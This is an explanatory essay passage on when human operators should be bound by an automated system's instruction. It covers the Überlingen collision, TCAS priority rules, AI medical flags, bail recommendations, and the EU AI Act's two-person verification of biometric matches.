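After a disaster, aviation adopted a fixed rule for which instruction takes priority when an air traffic controller and a collision-avoidance system conflict. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and gives pilots instructions to climb or descend. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, noticed the danger late and told the passenger jet to descend. Seconds later, the jet's TCAS gave an instruction to climb, but the crew followed the controller. The cargo crew followed their own TCAS instruction to descend, and the planes collided, killing all 71 people on board.

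German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets flight standards, then made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

This rule is workable for several reasons. The TCAS units on two converging aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. That protection can fail if one crew follows its own judgment, even if the judgment is good. The units also measure the distance and height difference between the aircraft, and update them more often than the controller's radar does. The controller at Überlingen did not know what TCAS had told either crew. Pilots have only seconds to choose between climbing and descending, too little time for a second opinion.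 An unnecessary climb of a few hundred feet usually does little harm.

The rule also determines who is responsible for the result. While a pilot is following a TCAS instruction, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others affected by the manoeuvre, and the pilot may leave the assigned altitude. Crews practise the response in simulators. They also report these events so that airlines and regulators can see whether the rule is working.

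A few medical devices nearly meet these conditions. An automated defibrillator measures the heart's rhythm and will deliver a shock only if it detects a rhythm that a shock can treat. The bystander using it has seconds to act and is usually worse than the device at identifying heart rhythms.

A flag for a brain bleed meets fewer of the conditions. The radiologist can see the same images and may know more about the patient. Following a false flag can do serious harm, as in the stroke case. No other doctor needs the radiologist to follow the software in order to decide safely, so there is nothing to coordinate. A hospital could still let the AI flag determine the procedure, as Aberdeen did. There, a flag always led to a senior review but never to a recall by itself.

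Bail decisions differ even more from cockpit decisions. A judge usually has time to hear an argument, and a needless detention can cost someone a job or a home. If judges had to follow every recommendation to detain, the court would never see how those defendants would have behaved if released, so the system's errors would stay hidden. The court could apply a bad rule for years without a visible failure like the Überlingen collision.

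### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act bars organisations from acting on a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum work, which includes many of the uses where a false match would do the most harm.

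Kempt and Nagel call for a second person when the first disagrees with the machine. The AI Act requires a second person even when the first agrees with the machine, because a match can lead to action against someone who is not there to object. Either verifier can prevent that action by refusing to confirm the match.

Suppose a system reports 100 false matches and 10 real ones, and each verifier confirms 10% of the false matches and 90% of the real ones. If their errors are independent, about 1 false match and 8 real ones pass both checks. If they always make the same errors, 10 false matches and 9 real ones pass, and the second verifier adds nothing. The word "separately" in the Act therefore matters, because a verifier who knows a colleague has confirmed the match may be tempted to agree.

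Verifiers also face different consequences for wrongly confirming a match than for wrongly rejecting one. When two verifiers wrongly confirm a match, they and the system have all made the same error. A verifier who refuses to confirm a real match has stopped the action alone, and if the suspect goes on to commit a crime, that verifier will be on record as the one who refused.
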